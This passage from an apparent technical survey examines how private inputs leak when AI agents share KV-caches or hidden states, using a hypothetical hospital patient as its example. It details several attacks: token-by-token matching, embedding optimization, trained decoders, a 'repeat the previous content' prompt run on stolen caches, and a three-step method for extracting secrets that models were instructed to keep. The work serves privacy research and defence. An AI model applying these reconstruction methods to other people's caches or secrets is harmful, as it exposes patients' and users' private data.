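A compromised agent has the same access as an honest receiver, but an attacker controls it. El Yagoubi and colleagues list malicious software dependencies and compromised tools as ways to gain that control. The attacker sees every state the agent receives, as well as the agent's own inputs, and can learn how the system works from inside it. Asif and colleagues assume an adversary who knows the model family and trains a decoder on the states, but cannot access the private inputs during the attack. What the attacker gets also depends on the agent's position. An attacker who controls the last agent in the hospital's chain gets everything from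 the agents before it, while one who controls the records agent gets only that agent's material, which would still be enough to harm Ana.

Someone with access to logs or shared memory may read the states months after the conversation. They can see any states the system saved, possibly from thousands of patients, and may know which model produced them if the system records that. The size of the caches offers some protection. In *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026), a team of agents running Qwen3-4B used about 279 MB of cache for each question, so an operator is unlikely to log every cache as routinely as text. But some systems, like the one in *Agent Memory Below the Prompt*, save caches to reuse them.

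Wang and colleagues study an eavesdropper who sees only the states that cross the network. They assume that the eavesdropper also has the models' weights, which is reasonable for models that anyone can download.

Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-in-the-Middle*, assume an observer with less knowledge. Their agents run different models and exchange caches through a converter. The observer obtains converted caches in transit or from storage, and knows only the receiver's public model. They tested 500 synthetic records, such as medical intake forms and bank disputes, each with ten private fields, and counted a field only if the attack recovered it exactly. With their default converter between Qwen models, the attack recovered all ten fields of every record. With converters between Llama models, it recovered names and diagnoses but not most strings of digits. Conversion therefore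 offers little protection if the receiver must still be able to use the cache, although a less accurate converter may garble an account number.

Encrypting the connection would stop an eavesdropper who lacks the key, but not the desk agent, an attacker who controls it, or anyone who can read the states after decryption.

### Caches inside serving systems

Even if a hospital's agents exchange only text, their KV-caches may still move between machines. Large services often process a prompt on one machine, then send the cache over a network to another machine that generates the answer. They also move caches out of scarce GPU memory and reuse them when prompts overlap. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a review of how companies run these models, lists prompt leakage between customers as a risk of sharing caches.

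vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running language models. Its *Security* page warns that all communication between machines, including KV-cache transfer, is insecure by default, and tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network. Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) repeats the warning and adds that Red Hat's own products isolate these machines by default.

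An error in vLLM shows how the isolation can fail. According to OSV's vulnerability record *CVE 2025 47277*, the developers intended one cache-transfer interface to be reachable only at a private address, but part of it listened on all of the machine's network addresses. The error affected versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4, and only in one configuration. It could let an attacker run code on the machine, which would put them in a good position to read any caches it handled, though nobody documented a theft of caches.

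Unlike someone watching traffic between agents, an intruder inside a serving system may see caches from many unrelated customers. But if the service runs a closed model, an intruder who captures only the traffic doesn't have the weights, which makes the caches harder to use.

Disclosure is learning what a cache contains, and tampering is changing it before the receiver uses it. Brito and Baquero found that altered caches can ruin a team's answers while the accompanying text still looks plausible. *KVMARK* (2026) treats privacy and integrity as separate problems, and a check that detects an altered cache does not stop anyone from reading it.

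### Text leaks too

Real agents often include far more in their text messages than the receiver needs, so it would be unfair to compare latent messages with an ideal text message that includes nothing extra. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a scheduling agent that returned a clean appointment confirmation to the user but had sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent.

The study covered 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, using five models released in 2024. Each run included two attempts at the same scenario, one by a single agent and one by a coordinator agent and a worker agent together. The table gives the share of 4,979 runs in which at least one private field leaked.

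| Where the field appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Shared memory, two agents | 46.7% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |

In 41.7% of runs, the two agents' final output contained nothing private, but a message or the shared memory did. The agents leaked something in 68.9% of runs, so an audit of final outputs would miss about three-fifths of the runs that leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as the share of violations that such an audit would miss, but it is a share of all runs.

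The rates depend heavily on the model and the scenarios. Messages leaked in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large. In a smaller test of four popular agent frameworks, with no attacker, messages leaked in 28% to 35% of runs. In the main experiment, they leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% of runs with the strongest kind of attack, so the agents mostly overshared without any encouragement. These figures don't support El Yagoubi and colleagues' explanation that attacks caused the higher rate in the main experiment.

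So a text message is not automatically safer than a latent one. If the records agent pastes Ana's whole file into its message, the receiver learns at least as much from the text as from the cache. But the differences between models indicate that a sender can be selective when it writes text, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet often was, whereas a raw cache includes the whole prompt whichever model produces it. The benchmark counts a run as leaking if even one field is exposed, so the 68.8% figure does not measure how much of the private information the messages exposed.

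Text can also leak a secret that it never mentions. In an attack described in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a number to keep secret and asked them for harmless, unrelated pieces of writing. The models always refused to reveal the number when asked for it directly.

1. The attacker takes the same public model, gives it secret numbers of the attacker's own choosing, and collects its answers to harmless requests.
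2. The attacker trains a small model to guess the digits from those answers.
3. The attacker sends similar requests to the system that holds the real secret, and runs the trained model on the replies.

The attacker sees only text, not probabilities or hidden states. For four-digit numbers, the best version of the attack recovered the whole number 82% of the time from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% of the time from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two of the eight models never leaked more than chance at that length. Fairoze and colleagues suggest that a model avoids writing the digits it has to protect, which lets the attacker infer those digits from their absence. The attack depends on the attacker knowing the secret's length and on the system's instructions identifying the value to protect.

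They also tried to infer facts about users, such as health conditions, from ordinary replies by Claude Opus 4.6. Their classifier detected about 64% of the true facts, but judging from the reported figures, it also flagged about 32% of the false ones. At a much stricter setting, it detected 14% of the true facts, compared with 8% for a language model that looked for facts the text stated or implied. The replies do leak private information, but an attacker would often be wrong about any one user.

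This weakens the earlier claim that an auditor can check a text message by reading it. However, the amounts of information differ greatly. A four-digit number carries about 13 bits, and recovering it takes a decoder trained for the particular model. The raw cache of an average hospital prompt can carry up to about 2,800 bits, which the receiver can use immediately. Fairoze and colleagues regard their results as a lower limit on what someone with access to a model's internal states could extract.

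Text is also easier to clean than a cache. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a filter that masked private fields in messages and shared memory unless the task required them. In 120 scenarios, it cut internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. The filter wouldn't catch the patterns that Fairoze and colleagues exploited, but it could remove Ana's address from a message. The hospital could delete the cache positions that hold the address, but later positions might still carry traces of it.

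## How an input is reconstructed from hidden states and KV-caches

An observer who intercepts the records agent's cache must turn 24 MB of numbers back into Ana Ruiz's file. Most methods work by guessing the prompt. The model computes its states from the prompt by a fixed procedure, so anyone with the same weights can run a guess through the model and compare the result with the intercepted numbers. A match proves the guess right only if no other prompt gives the same numbers.

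### Whether two prompts can give the same state

Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of four words, numbered 1 to 4: "Ana", "takes", "lithium" and "ibuprofen". Its hidden state at each position is a single number, the current word's number plus half of the previous state. "Ana takes lithium" gives the states 1, 2.5 and 4.25. "Ana ibuprofen takes" gives 1, 4.5 and 4.25. Both prompts end in the same state, which is called a collision, so an observer who has only the final state can't tell which of them produced it.

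The collision comes from the round numbers in the example. If the model added 0.53 of the previous state instead of half, the final states would be 4.34 and 4.40. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that collisions in full-sized language models are coincidences of the same kind. ("Injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs.) Their theorem concerns the last-layer hidden state at the final token of the prompt, and it has four conditions:

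- The model is a transformer that reads from left to right, with at least one attention head in each layer, a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- Every component is real-analytic, which means that near any point a power series describes it exactly. Nikolaou and colleagues prove this for the activation functions that modern models use.
- The initial weights are random draws from a continuous distribution.
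- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, with probability one,

$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{r}(s;\theta_T) \neq \mathbf{r}(s';\theta_T)$$

for every pair of prompts $s$ and $s'$, where $\mathbf{r}$ is the final hidden state and $\theta_T$ stands for the weights after $T$ training steps.

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' final states as a function of the weights. This function is analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different final states. If the prompts differ in the last token, the weights can pass that token's embedding straight through. If they differ earlier, one attention head can attend to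 the first difference. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of producing a collision, where two prompts have the same final state. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, this holds for all of them at once. Training doesn't introduce collisions either, because a training step can't map a region of weights that has volume to a set that has none.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extends the result by treating each layer separately and covering common optimizers such as Adam, but it does not cover training that clips gradients or updates weights at low precision. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to next-token probabilities.

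This mathematics applies to real numbers, but computers round them. At 16 bits per number, one hidden state of Qwen3-4B takes up 40,960 bits. Those bits have fewer possible values than there are possible prompts of 2,400 tokens, so some prompts of that length must share a final state. Almost all of these prompts would be gibberish, so the practical question is whether realistic prompts share a final state.

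In tests so far, different inputs have almost never produced the same hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final states of 100,000 passages of web text, encyclopedia articles and code, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any of the models they tested. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, and they counted a collision only below 0.000001. Von Strauss also found none in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with the states rounded to 8 bits. Rounding the states to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding the weights to 4 bits, but this is a different test because it changes the model without rounding its states.

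### Why a unique answer can still be hard to find

The theorem guarantees that only one prompt fits the final state, but it gives no quick way to find that prompt. Trying every possible prompt is infeasible, because Qwen3-4B's vocabulary allows more than $10^{103}$ prompts of 20 tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from the final state alone to future work. Their algorithm needs the hidden state at every position of one layer.

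Designs for latent communication differ in how much they expose to an observer. A raw cache exposes keys and values at every position, while the activation transfer that Ramesh and Li proposed sends one vector for the whole prompt. The exact recoveries described below don't show that an observer could extract the full prompt from that vector.

The published methods also differ in what else the observer must have.

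| Method | Part of the state | What else the observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Solving equations | Keys or values from the first layer | That layer's weights and the embedding table |
| Matching tokens | One layer, every position | The weights up to that layer |
| Optimizing an input | One layer, every position | The weights up to that layer |
| Training a decoder | One layer, every position | Many example texts with their states from the same model |
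| Asking the model to repeat | All layers of the cache | A working copy of the model, or a close relative |

### Solving for the input of a layer

A layer computes its keys and values by multiplying known matrices by the vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ at each position, so an observer can try to reverse the multiplication:

$$\mathbf{x}_i = \mathbf{v}_i \,(W^V)^{-1}.$$

The same method works for keys once the observer has undone the rotation that encodes their position. In the first layer, the method recovers the token's embedding, so the observer only has to find the nearest entry in the embedding table to identify the token.

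*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack on 1,000 real conversations between users and chatbots. The reconstructions were scored with BERTScore, which compares their meaning with that of the original text. A perfect copy scores 1, and a failed attack in these tests usually scored below 0.1. On LLaMA-7B, the attack scored 1.000 with the first layer's cache, 0.065 with the middle layer's and 0.092 with the last layer's. It fails in deeper layers because the equations return a hidden state that already mixes in other words, so it matches no entry in the embedding table.

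Inversion is also difficult in the first layer of newer models. These models save memory by making keys and values shorter than the hidden state, so the projection matrix is not square and has no inverse. In Qwen3-4B, the key and value at one position together contain 2,048 numbers, too few to determine the 2,560 numbers in a hidden state. At the first layer, Luo and colleagues scored 0.071 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.229 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B, where an approximate solution scored 1.000.

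None of this protects a raw cache from Qwen3-4B, because the observer can look up the tokens instead of solving equations. In the first layer, the value at a position depends only on the token there, so an observer can compute the values for all 151,936 vocabulary entries in advance, store them in a table of about 311 MB, and look up each value from the stolen cache. Ana's file would take 162 lookups. The more elaborate methods matter when the first layer is missing or the sender transmits hidden states from deeper in the model.

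### Matching one token at a time

In the four-word model, suppose the observer has intercepted the states 1, 2.5 and 4.25. They test each word in the first position and keep the one that produces the state 1. They then start the prompt with that word and test each word in the second position.

| Recovered so far | Ana | takes | lithium | ibuprofen | Intercepted | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
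| (nothing) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Ana |
| Ana | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | takes |
| Ana takes | 2.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 | 5.25 | 4.25 | lithium |

This takes 12 tests, compared with 64 if the observer tried every possible three-word prompt. The collision with "Ana ibuprofen takes" is no longer a problem, because the two prompts have different states at the second word. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$, the number of tests falls from as many as $V^T$ to at most $T \times V$. The upper limit is now about 25 million for an average hospital prompt on Qwen3-4B. The shortcut requires a model that reads from left to right, because otherwise the state at one position would also depend on later words, which the observer hasn't recovered yet.

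Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Hidden No More* to recover prompts from services that run a model on a client's behalf, including services that shuffle the hidden states to disguise them. Their earlier paper, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), describes the attack in more detail. Two computers rarely produce exactly the same hidden states, because graphics chips round differently from run to run. The attack therefore accepts a token if its state falls within a small distance of the intercepted one. It tests likely next tokens first, so it finds the right one after about 100 tests on average instead of having to test half the vocabulary, and it recovers a 50-token prompt in around two minutes instead of many hours.

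Thomas and colleagues tested 1,000 web texts, each cut to at most 50 tokens, and recovered every one exactly from each of six layers of Gemma-2-2B. On Llama-3.1-8B, they recovered all of them from layers 1 to 16, 99.9% from layer 21 and 99.7% from layer 26. A few trials with prompts of more than 200 tokens went about as well. The rare failures happened when a likely but wrong word matched closely enough for the attack to accept it before trying the right one. Accidental repetitions, as in "the price price was high", could cause this.

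SIPIT, Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, uses gradients to choose which tokens to test first. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Testing tokens in random order also recovered every prompt but took more than an hour. On Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, SIPIT recovered 50 prompts of 10 tokens without an error, after testing about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position. Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that SIPIT tolerates noise in the states smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

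Luo and colleagues applied matching to keys and values. Their attack processes candidate tokens in batches of 256 and accepts a token if its distance from the stolen cache is more than three standard deviations below the batch mean. In an improved version, the attacker first runs known texts through the model to learn how far right and wrong tokens usually fall from the target, then sets the threshold accordingly. This adds little to what the attacker needs when the model is public, since anyone with the weights can do it.

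| Model that produced the cache | Method | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Matching | 0.449 | 0.769 | 0.611 |
| LLaMA-7B | With prior knowledge | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Matching | 0.918 | 0.552 | 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | With prior knowledge | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Matching | 0.642 | 0.492 | 0.635 |
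| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | With prior knowledge | 0.894 | 0.258 | 0.762 |

The threshold makes such a difference because errors accumulate over a prompt. Luo and colleagues calculate that, with the simple rule, the attack picks the right token 91.84% of the time if 63 wrong candidates come before it. At that rate, only 18% of 20-token prompts would be entirely correct. A wrong token also becomes part of the prompt the attacker uses for every later comparison.

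For the fine-tuned model, the attacker had only the weights of the public model it was based on. The first-layer results support Luo and colleagues' description of the attack as highly effective in this setting, but with prior knowledge the middle layer scored only 0.258, worse than with the simple rule. When they attacked LLaMA-2-7B using the weights of LLaMA-7B, a similar but separately trained model, every score was below 0.1. Fine-tuning a public model and keeping the new weights secret would therefore make matching harder for someone attacking the hospital, but wouldn't prevent it. Training a model from scratch and keeping its weights secret would stop this attack.

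One layer of the cache is enough for matching, so sending only selected layers, as KVComm does, doesn't hide the prompt from an observer who has the weights.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that any system that stores or transmits hidden states is handling the user's exact words, and should have the same data-protection duties as one that stores the prompt. The results support this for states that cover every position of a prompt, at least when the weights are public, but the support is weaker for a single vector.

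### Adjusting an input until its states match

Instead of testing real words, an observer can start with arbitrary numbers in place of the embeddings and improve them gradually. They run these made-up embeddings $\mathbf{w}$ through the first $\ell$ layers, measure how far the result is from the intercepted states, and use gradients to reduce the distance:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{w}} \; d\big(\psi_\ell(\mathbf{w}),\, \mathbf{h}_\ell\big).$$

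Here $\psi_\ell$ is the first $\ell$ layers, $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ are the intercepted states, and $d$ is the distance. Finally, the observer replaces each vector in $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ with the nearest real token embedding.

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng et al., 2025) presents two versions. The first adjusts the embeddings directly, which works for early layers but breaks down in deeper ones, where the gradients become enormous. The second, for deeper layers, represents each embedding as a mixture of about 4,000 fixed vectors and adjusts the proportions, which keeps the gradients under control. The default is 50,000 rounds of adjustment.

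The table shows results for 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens on the 32-layer Llama-2-7B. F1 falls when the reconstruction misses tokens or adds wrong ones, and a perfect reconstruction scores 100.

| Layer | Version | F1 | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Direct | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| 8 | Mixture | 82.6 | 48.2% |
| 16 | Mixture | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| 24 | Mixture | 75.3 | 27.4% |
| 32 | Mixture | 56.0 | 4.0% |

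Dong and colleagues reconstructed a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with an F1 of 86.88. Across the 25 longest prompts in each of two medical collections, the best settings gave average F1 scores of 96.7 and 97.9. None of the long prompts was reconstructed exactly. In one example, the attack changed "friend" to "boyfriend", and elsewhere it inserted fragments such as "Sony". A reader could still follow nearly all of the reconstructed text, but an error in Ana's file might change the dose.

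The attack also works on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, where it scored 88.3 on mental-health prompts but needed seven times as much time and ten times as much memory as on an 8-billion-parameter model. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it exactly recovered 64% of the prompts in one set of long coding problems. Dong and colleagues suspect that an extra term in Qwen2.5's attention makes its states easier to invert, but they didn't test this.

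Dong and colleagues used optimization because searching over whole token sequences is infeasible. Token-by-token matching also avoids that search, and it has been more accurate with the same access to weights and states. Optimization, however, adjusts all positions together, so one wrong word doesn't necessarily ruin the rest.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (July 2026), Słowikowski and Majewski tried to reconstruct 10-token prompts from the last layer of GPT-2 Small, optimizing one position at a time. After each optimization, they tested the nearest real tokens and kept the first one that reproduced the intercepted state. They recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with their standard settings and 97.5% with their most thorough ones. They credit the improvement to testing up to 10,000 nearby tokens instead of 2,000, but the thorough settings also doubled the number of optimization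 steps. In a separate test, more steps alone raised the rate to about 84%.

On 100 of the same prompts, SIPIT recovered everything at 0.65 seconds per token, while the most thorough version of Słowikowski and Majewski's method recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token. Their method is more useful for showing when a reconstruction has failed. They feed the recovered tokens back through the model and add up the differences between the resulting states and the intercepted ones. By the end of a prompt, the total was about ten orders of magnitude larger for wrong reconstructions than for correct ones, so an attacker can check a result without seeing the original text.

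They also conclude that names, numbers and technical terms are easier to recover than common words, because common words have embeddings that lie close together. The explanation is plausible, but much of the evidence is a count of failures in which "the", "and" and "of" rank near the top. Common words would rank high in such a count even if every word were equally hard to recover, because they occur more often.

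### Training a decoder

An observer without the model's weights can collect many texts and the states the model produces for them, then train a second network to translate states into text. Asif and colleagues assume this type of adversary. The idea is older than latent communication. In 2023, Morris and colleagues introduced Vec2Text, which reconstructs text from sentence embeddings, single vectors that each summarize a whole text. According to Słowikowski and Majewski, Vec2Text starts with a guess and uses a trained model to revise it repeatedly to bring its embedding closer to the target.

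Dong and colleagues trained T5, a small translation-style language model, to read hidden states from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The training texts were short instructions.

| Test texts | Average length | F1 | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same collection as the training texts | 26 tokens | 96.9 | 61.4% |
| Instructions written by people | 89 tokens | 65.8 | 13.0% |
| Synthetic prompts | 177 tokens | 72.9 | 0% |

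The decoder does very well on short texts like those it was trained on, and much worse on others. A version trained on longer, general-purpose prompts reconstructed mental-health questions from the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 with an F1 of 90.8, but scored 60.4 on coding problems. An observer who wants to reconstruct hospital files would do best to train the decoder on similar medical text.

The decoder's mistakes are also harder to notice than those of optimization, which leaves obvious errors such as words from other languages. The decoder writes fluent text but can leave out whole sentences, usually from the middle or end, so a reader can't tell that Ana's file also had a line about her kidneys.

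If the hidden model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the observer can also train the public model to imitate it and run the optimization attack on the imitation. Dong and colleagues could nearly always identify which public family a model came from using its hidden states. When they then attacked an imitation, their best F1 on mental-health prompts was 43.4, less than half their score with the real weights.

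Trained decoders may also be more sensitive to depth than matching is. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* takes its title from the belief that deep layers are too abstract to invert, which is partly true for methods that have to learn or approximate the inverse. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes three attacks that exploit clusters in the hidden states. Two of them recovered over 90% of the input, and early layers were more vulnerable than later ones. Matching runs each candidate through the same layers as the original text, so it doesn't need to approximate the inverse, and depth made almost no difference in Thomas and colleagues' tests.

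### Asking the model to repeat what it holds

The simplest attack uses the cache for its normal purpose, generating text. Luo and colleagues loaded a stolen cache into a copy of the model, added the instruction "Repeat the previous content", and let the model write. The model treats the stolen keys and values as its own context. The attack requires no search or training and takes a single run.

The output is usually a paraphrase or a partial copy, but a paraphrase would be enough to reveal that Ana takes lithium. Across the models where the attack worked, the average BERTScore was 0.58, well below the near-perfect scores of the best matching attack. LLaMA-7B was the most exposed, at 0.765, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B the least, at 0.422.

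The attack needs the cache from every layer, while matching needs only one, but it tolerates small differences between models better. It scored 0.610 when the public Llama-3.1-8B read a cache from its fine-tuned relative and 0.616 when the model read its own. It failed with a cache from a separately trained model, scoring 0.087 when LLaMA-7B read a cache from LLaMA-2-7B. Luo and colleagues expect the attack to survive memory-saving methods that discard parts of a cache, because the remaining parts preserve the general meaning of the input. Those methods would disrupt matching, which compares the numbers at each position.

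The desk agent already has everything this attack requires, so a user chatting with it could try the same instruction without stealing a cache.

### When a cache is translated for another model

Baser and colleagues recovered their synthetic records from translated caches by table lookup. They built the table from the receiver's first-layer keys and values. For each position in the translated cache, they chose the token with the nearest entry.

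The lookup treats each position separately, so a mistake at one token doesn't affect the next. With converters between Qwen models and between Ministral models, it recovered 94.5% to 100% of tokens. Converters between Llama models were less accurate in the first layer, and the lookup recovered 79.4% to 94.1%. Because of these errors, it didn't recover most strings of digits intact in the Llama tests.

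Sending only the deeper layers still leaks much of the input. Baser and colleagues trained simple classifiers on public text to identify tokens from deeper layers of the translated Qwen caches, and the classifiers recovered 51% to 86% of the tokens.

An observer needs the weights of the sender's model, or of a closely related one, to match tokens against an untranslated cache, but needs only the receiver's model to read a translated cache. If the hospital's records agent ran on a private model and its desk agent on a public one, translating the cache would make Ana's file easier to recover for anyone who intercepted the cache on its way to the desk agent.

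Baser and colleagues argue that any useful converter has this weakness because it must reproduce the receiver's first-layer states, which identify the tokens. This argument applies to converters that replace the receiver's cache, but it doesn't directly cover Cache-to-Cache, which keeps the receiver's own cache and adds to it.

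## Leakage defined as the gain from seeing the message

An observer who correctly names Ana Ruiz's illness may have guessed it rather than learned it from the cache. If half of a clinic's patients have the same diagnosis, someone can guess that diagnosis for every patient and be right half the time without intercepting anything. A measure of leakage therefore has to subtract what the observer could have guessed. Asif and colleagues do this by comparing the errors of an attacker who has seen the agents' messages with those of an attacker who hasn't.

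### Two losses and the gap between them

The attacker gives a probability to every possible secret, and the score depends on the probability it gave to the true one. If that probability was $p$, the loss is $-\log p$. An attacker who was certain of the right answer has a loss of 0. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.61. (These are natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) With $s$ for the sensitive input and $M$ for the messages the attacker observes, the average losses with and without the messages are

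$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(s \mid M)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(s)\right].$$

The first is the reconstruction loss, and a trained decoder supplies its probabilities. The second is the prior loss. Leakage is the gap between them, which Asif and colleagues also divide by the prior loss:

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}}.$$

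A value of 0 means that the messages didn't help, and 1 means that the attacker was always certain and always right.

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of 8,022 cases of 235 diseases for their simulated hospitals. If all 235 diseases were equally common, the prior loss would be $\ln 235 = 5.46$ nats. Suppose an attacker who sees the messages has an average loss of 1.5 nats. The gain is then 3.96 nats, or 0.73 of the prior loss, and the geometric mean of the probability the attacker assigns to the right disease rises from 0.43% to 22%.

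By the formula, a higher number means more leakage. But Asif and colleagues report the quantity as "reconstruction difficulty", and in their results a higher number means better protection. They report 0.31 for a raw cache and 0.82 for one that their filter has altered. They don't state it, but these figures make sense if they are one minus the gap. The gaps would then be 0.69 and 0.18.

### One connection or all of them

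The measured leakage depends on which messages $M$ includes. Asif and colleagues call it local leakage when the attacker observes one message from one agent to another, and system-level leakage when the attacker observes every message in the system.

The two can differ completely. Suppose Ana takes one of four equally common drugs. The records agent sends the pharmacy agent a list of the four drugs in random order and sends the desk agent the position of Ana's drug on that list.

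| What the observer has | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither message | 1.39 nats | – |
| The list | 1.39 nats | 0 |
| The position | 1.39 nats | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1.39 nats |

An auditor who tested each connection separately would find no leakage, but anyone who listened to both would know what Ana takes. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes tests for this kind of leakage in groups of agents. Its scenarios split a sensitive fact between agents so that none reveals it alone. Combining their outputs still posed a significant risk, even when each agent followed standard privacy practices.

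The distinction matters most when senders filter or compress what they send, since each message may then look safe by itself.

### A lower bound on the information

Two of the same researchers, Asif and Amiri, had earlier used a different definition for chains of agents, in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). An agent in their chain never transmits its private input, but its output depends on that input statistically, and later agents reuse the output. They measured the leakage as mutual information, which is how much the messages reduce the uncertainty of an observer with unlimited skill:

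$$I(s;M) = H(s) - H(s \mid M).$$

$H(s)$ is the average loss of someone who knows the true frequency of every secret and nothing else. If the prior in Asif and colleagues' definition uses the true frequencies, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}$ equals $H(s)$. $H(s \mid M)$ is the loss of a perfect attacker, who draws exactly the right conclusions from the messages. A real attacker uses probabilities $q(s \mid M)$ that differ from the correct ones, and pays for the difference:

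$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = H(s \mid M) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid M)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid M)\big)\right].$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. It is never negative. Subtracting this line from the prior loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = I(s;M) - \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\right] \le I(s;M).$$

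So the gap is a lower bound on the mutual information. In the example with 235 diseases, a gain of 3.96 nats means that, apart from sampling error, the messages carry at least that much information about the disease, and they could carry all 5.46 nats. A large gap proves leakage, but a small one may only mean that the attacker predicted poorly from the messages.

Mutual information would be a poor score for a raw cache. Different prompts almost never produce the same cache, so mutual information is at its maximum before anyone runs an attack. It is also at its maximum for a single final hidden state, which is much harder to invert, and for a cache whose numbers someone has reversibly scrambled. Asif and colleagues' gap is more informative here because it depends on what an attacker achieved, but that dependence is also its main weakness.

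### Weak attackers

Asif and colleagues assume an attacker strong enough to come close to the lowest possible loss. To test how much the attacker's strength matters, they trained three decoders on the same kind of filtered caches from a chain of four Qwen3-4B agents. A small network that read an average over all positions recovered the secret in 28.5% of cases, a two-layer transformer in 32.0%, and a four-layer transformer in 36.5%. They didn't test larger decoders, which might recover the secret more often.

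The choice of attack mattered much more in the hospital study. Given raw Qwen3-4B caches, a trained classifier identified the disease in the retrieved case 62% of the time, compared with 97% for a decoder that wrote out the record. If Wang and colleagues had run only the classifier, more than a third of the diagnoses would have looked safe.

An attacker can also score badly because it is overconfident. Suppose it assigns near certainty to the right disease in 80% of cases and a probability of one in a trillion in the other 20%. Its average loss is about 5.53 nats, slightly worse than the 5.46 for an attacker with no information, so the gap is negative even though the overconfident attacker diagnosed four out of five patients correctly. An evaluation should therefore report how often the attacker was right as well as its loss.

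Asif and colleagues report both, and the two don't always agree. They compared adding noise to the cache with a version of their filter trained on one connection at a time. Noise did better on reconstruction difficulty (0.79 versus 0.74), but the attacker succeeded more often against it (33.2% of the time versus 25.9%).

### Baselines that know too little

The lower bound holds only if the prior is right. If the evaluator uses an estimate $\hat{p}(s)$ instead of the true frequencies, the gap becomes

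$$I(s;M) + D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat{p}) - \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid M)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid M)\big)\right],$$

and the new term inflates it. Suppose one disease accounts for half of all cases and the other 234 share the rest equally. The true prior loss is 3.42 nats, but an evaluator who treats all diseases as equally common will use 5.46. An attacker who ignores the messages and simply knows the frequencies then appears to gain 2.04 nats, or 0.37 of the total, from messages it never read.

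Side information has a similar effect. In the hospital study, the attacker knows the new patient's symptoms, which give away a lot about the disease in the similar past case that each hospital retrieves. With the symptoms but no transmitted state, the trained attackers that Wang and colleagues used on Qwen3-4B still named the disease in 17% to 27% of cases. Picking at random from 235 would succeed in 0.43%. A fair baseline gives both attackers the same side information $B$:

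$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(s \mid B)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(s \mid B, M)\right].$$

*Conditional probing* (2021) proposes a comparison of this kind for studying a model's internal representations. One predictor receives the baseline and the representation, the other receives the baseline and a row of zeros, and the difference in their performance measures what the representation adds. Wang and colleagues' no-transmission control follows the same logic. Side information can also make a message more revealing. If the message gives the position of Ana's drug in a list of four, an observer who already has the list can identify the drug.

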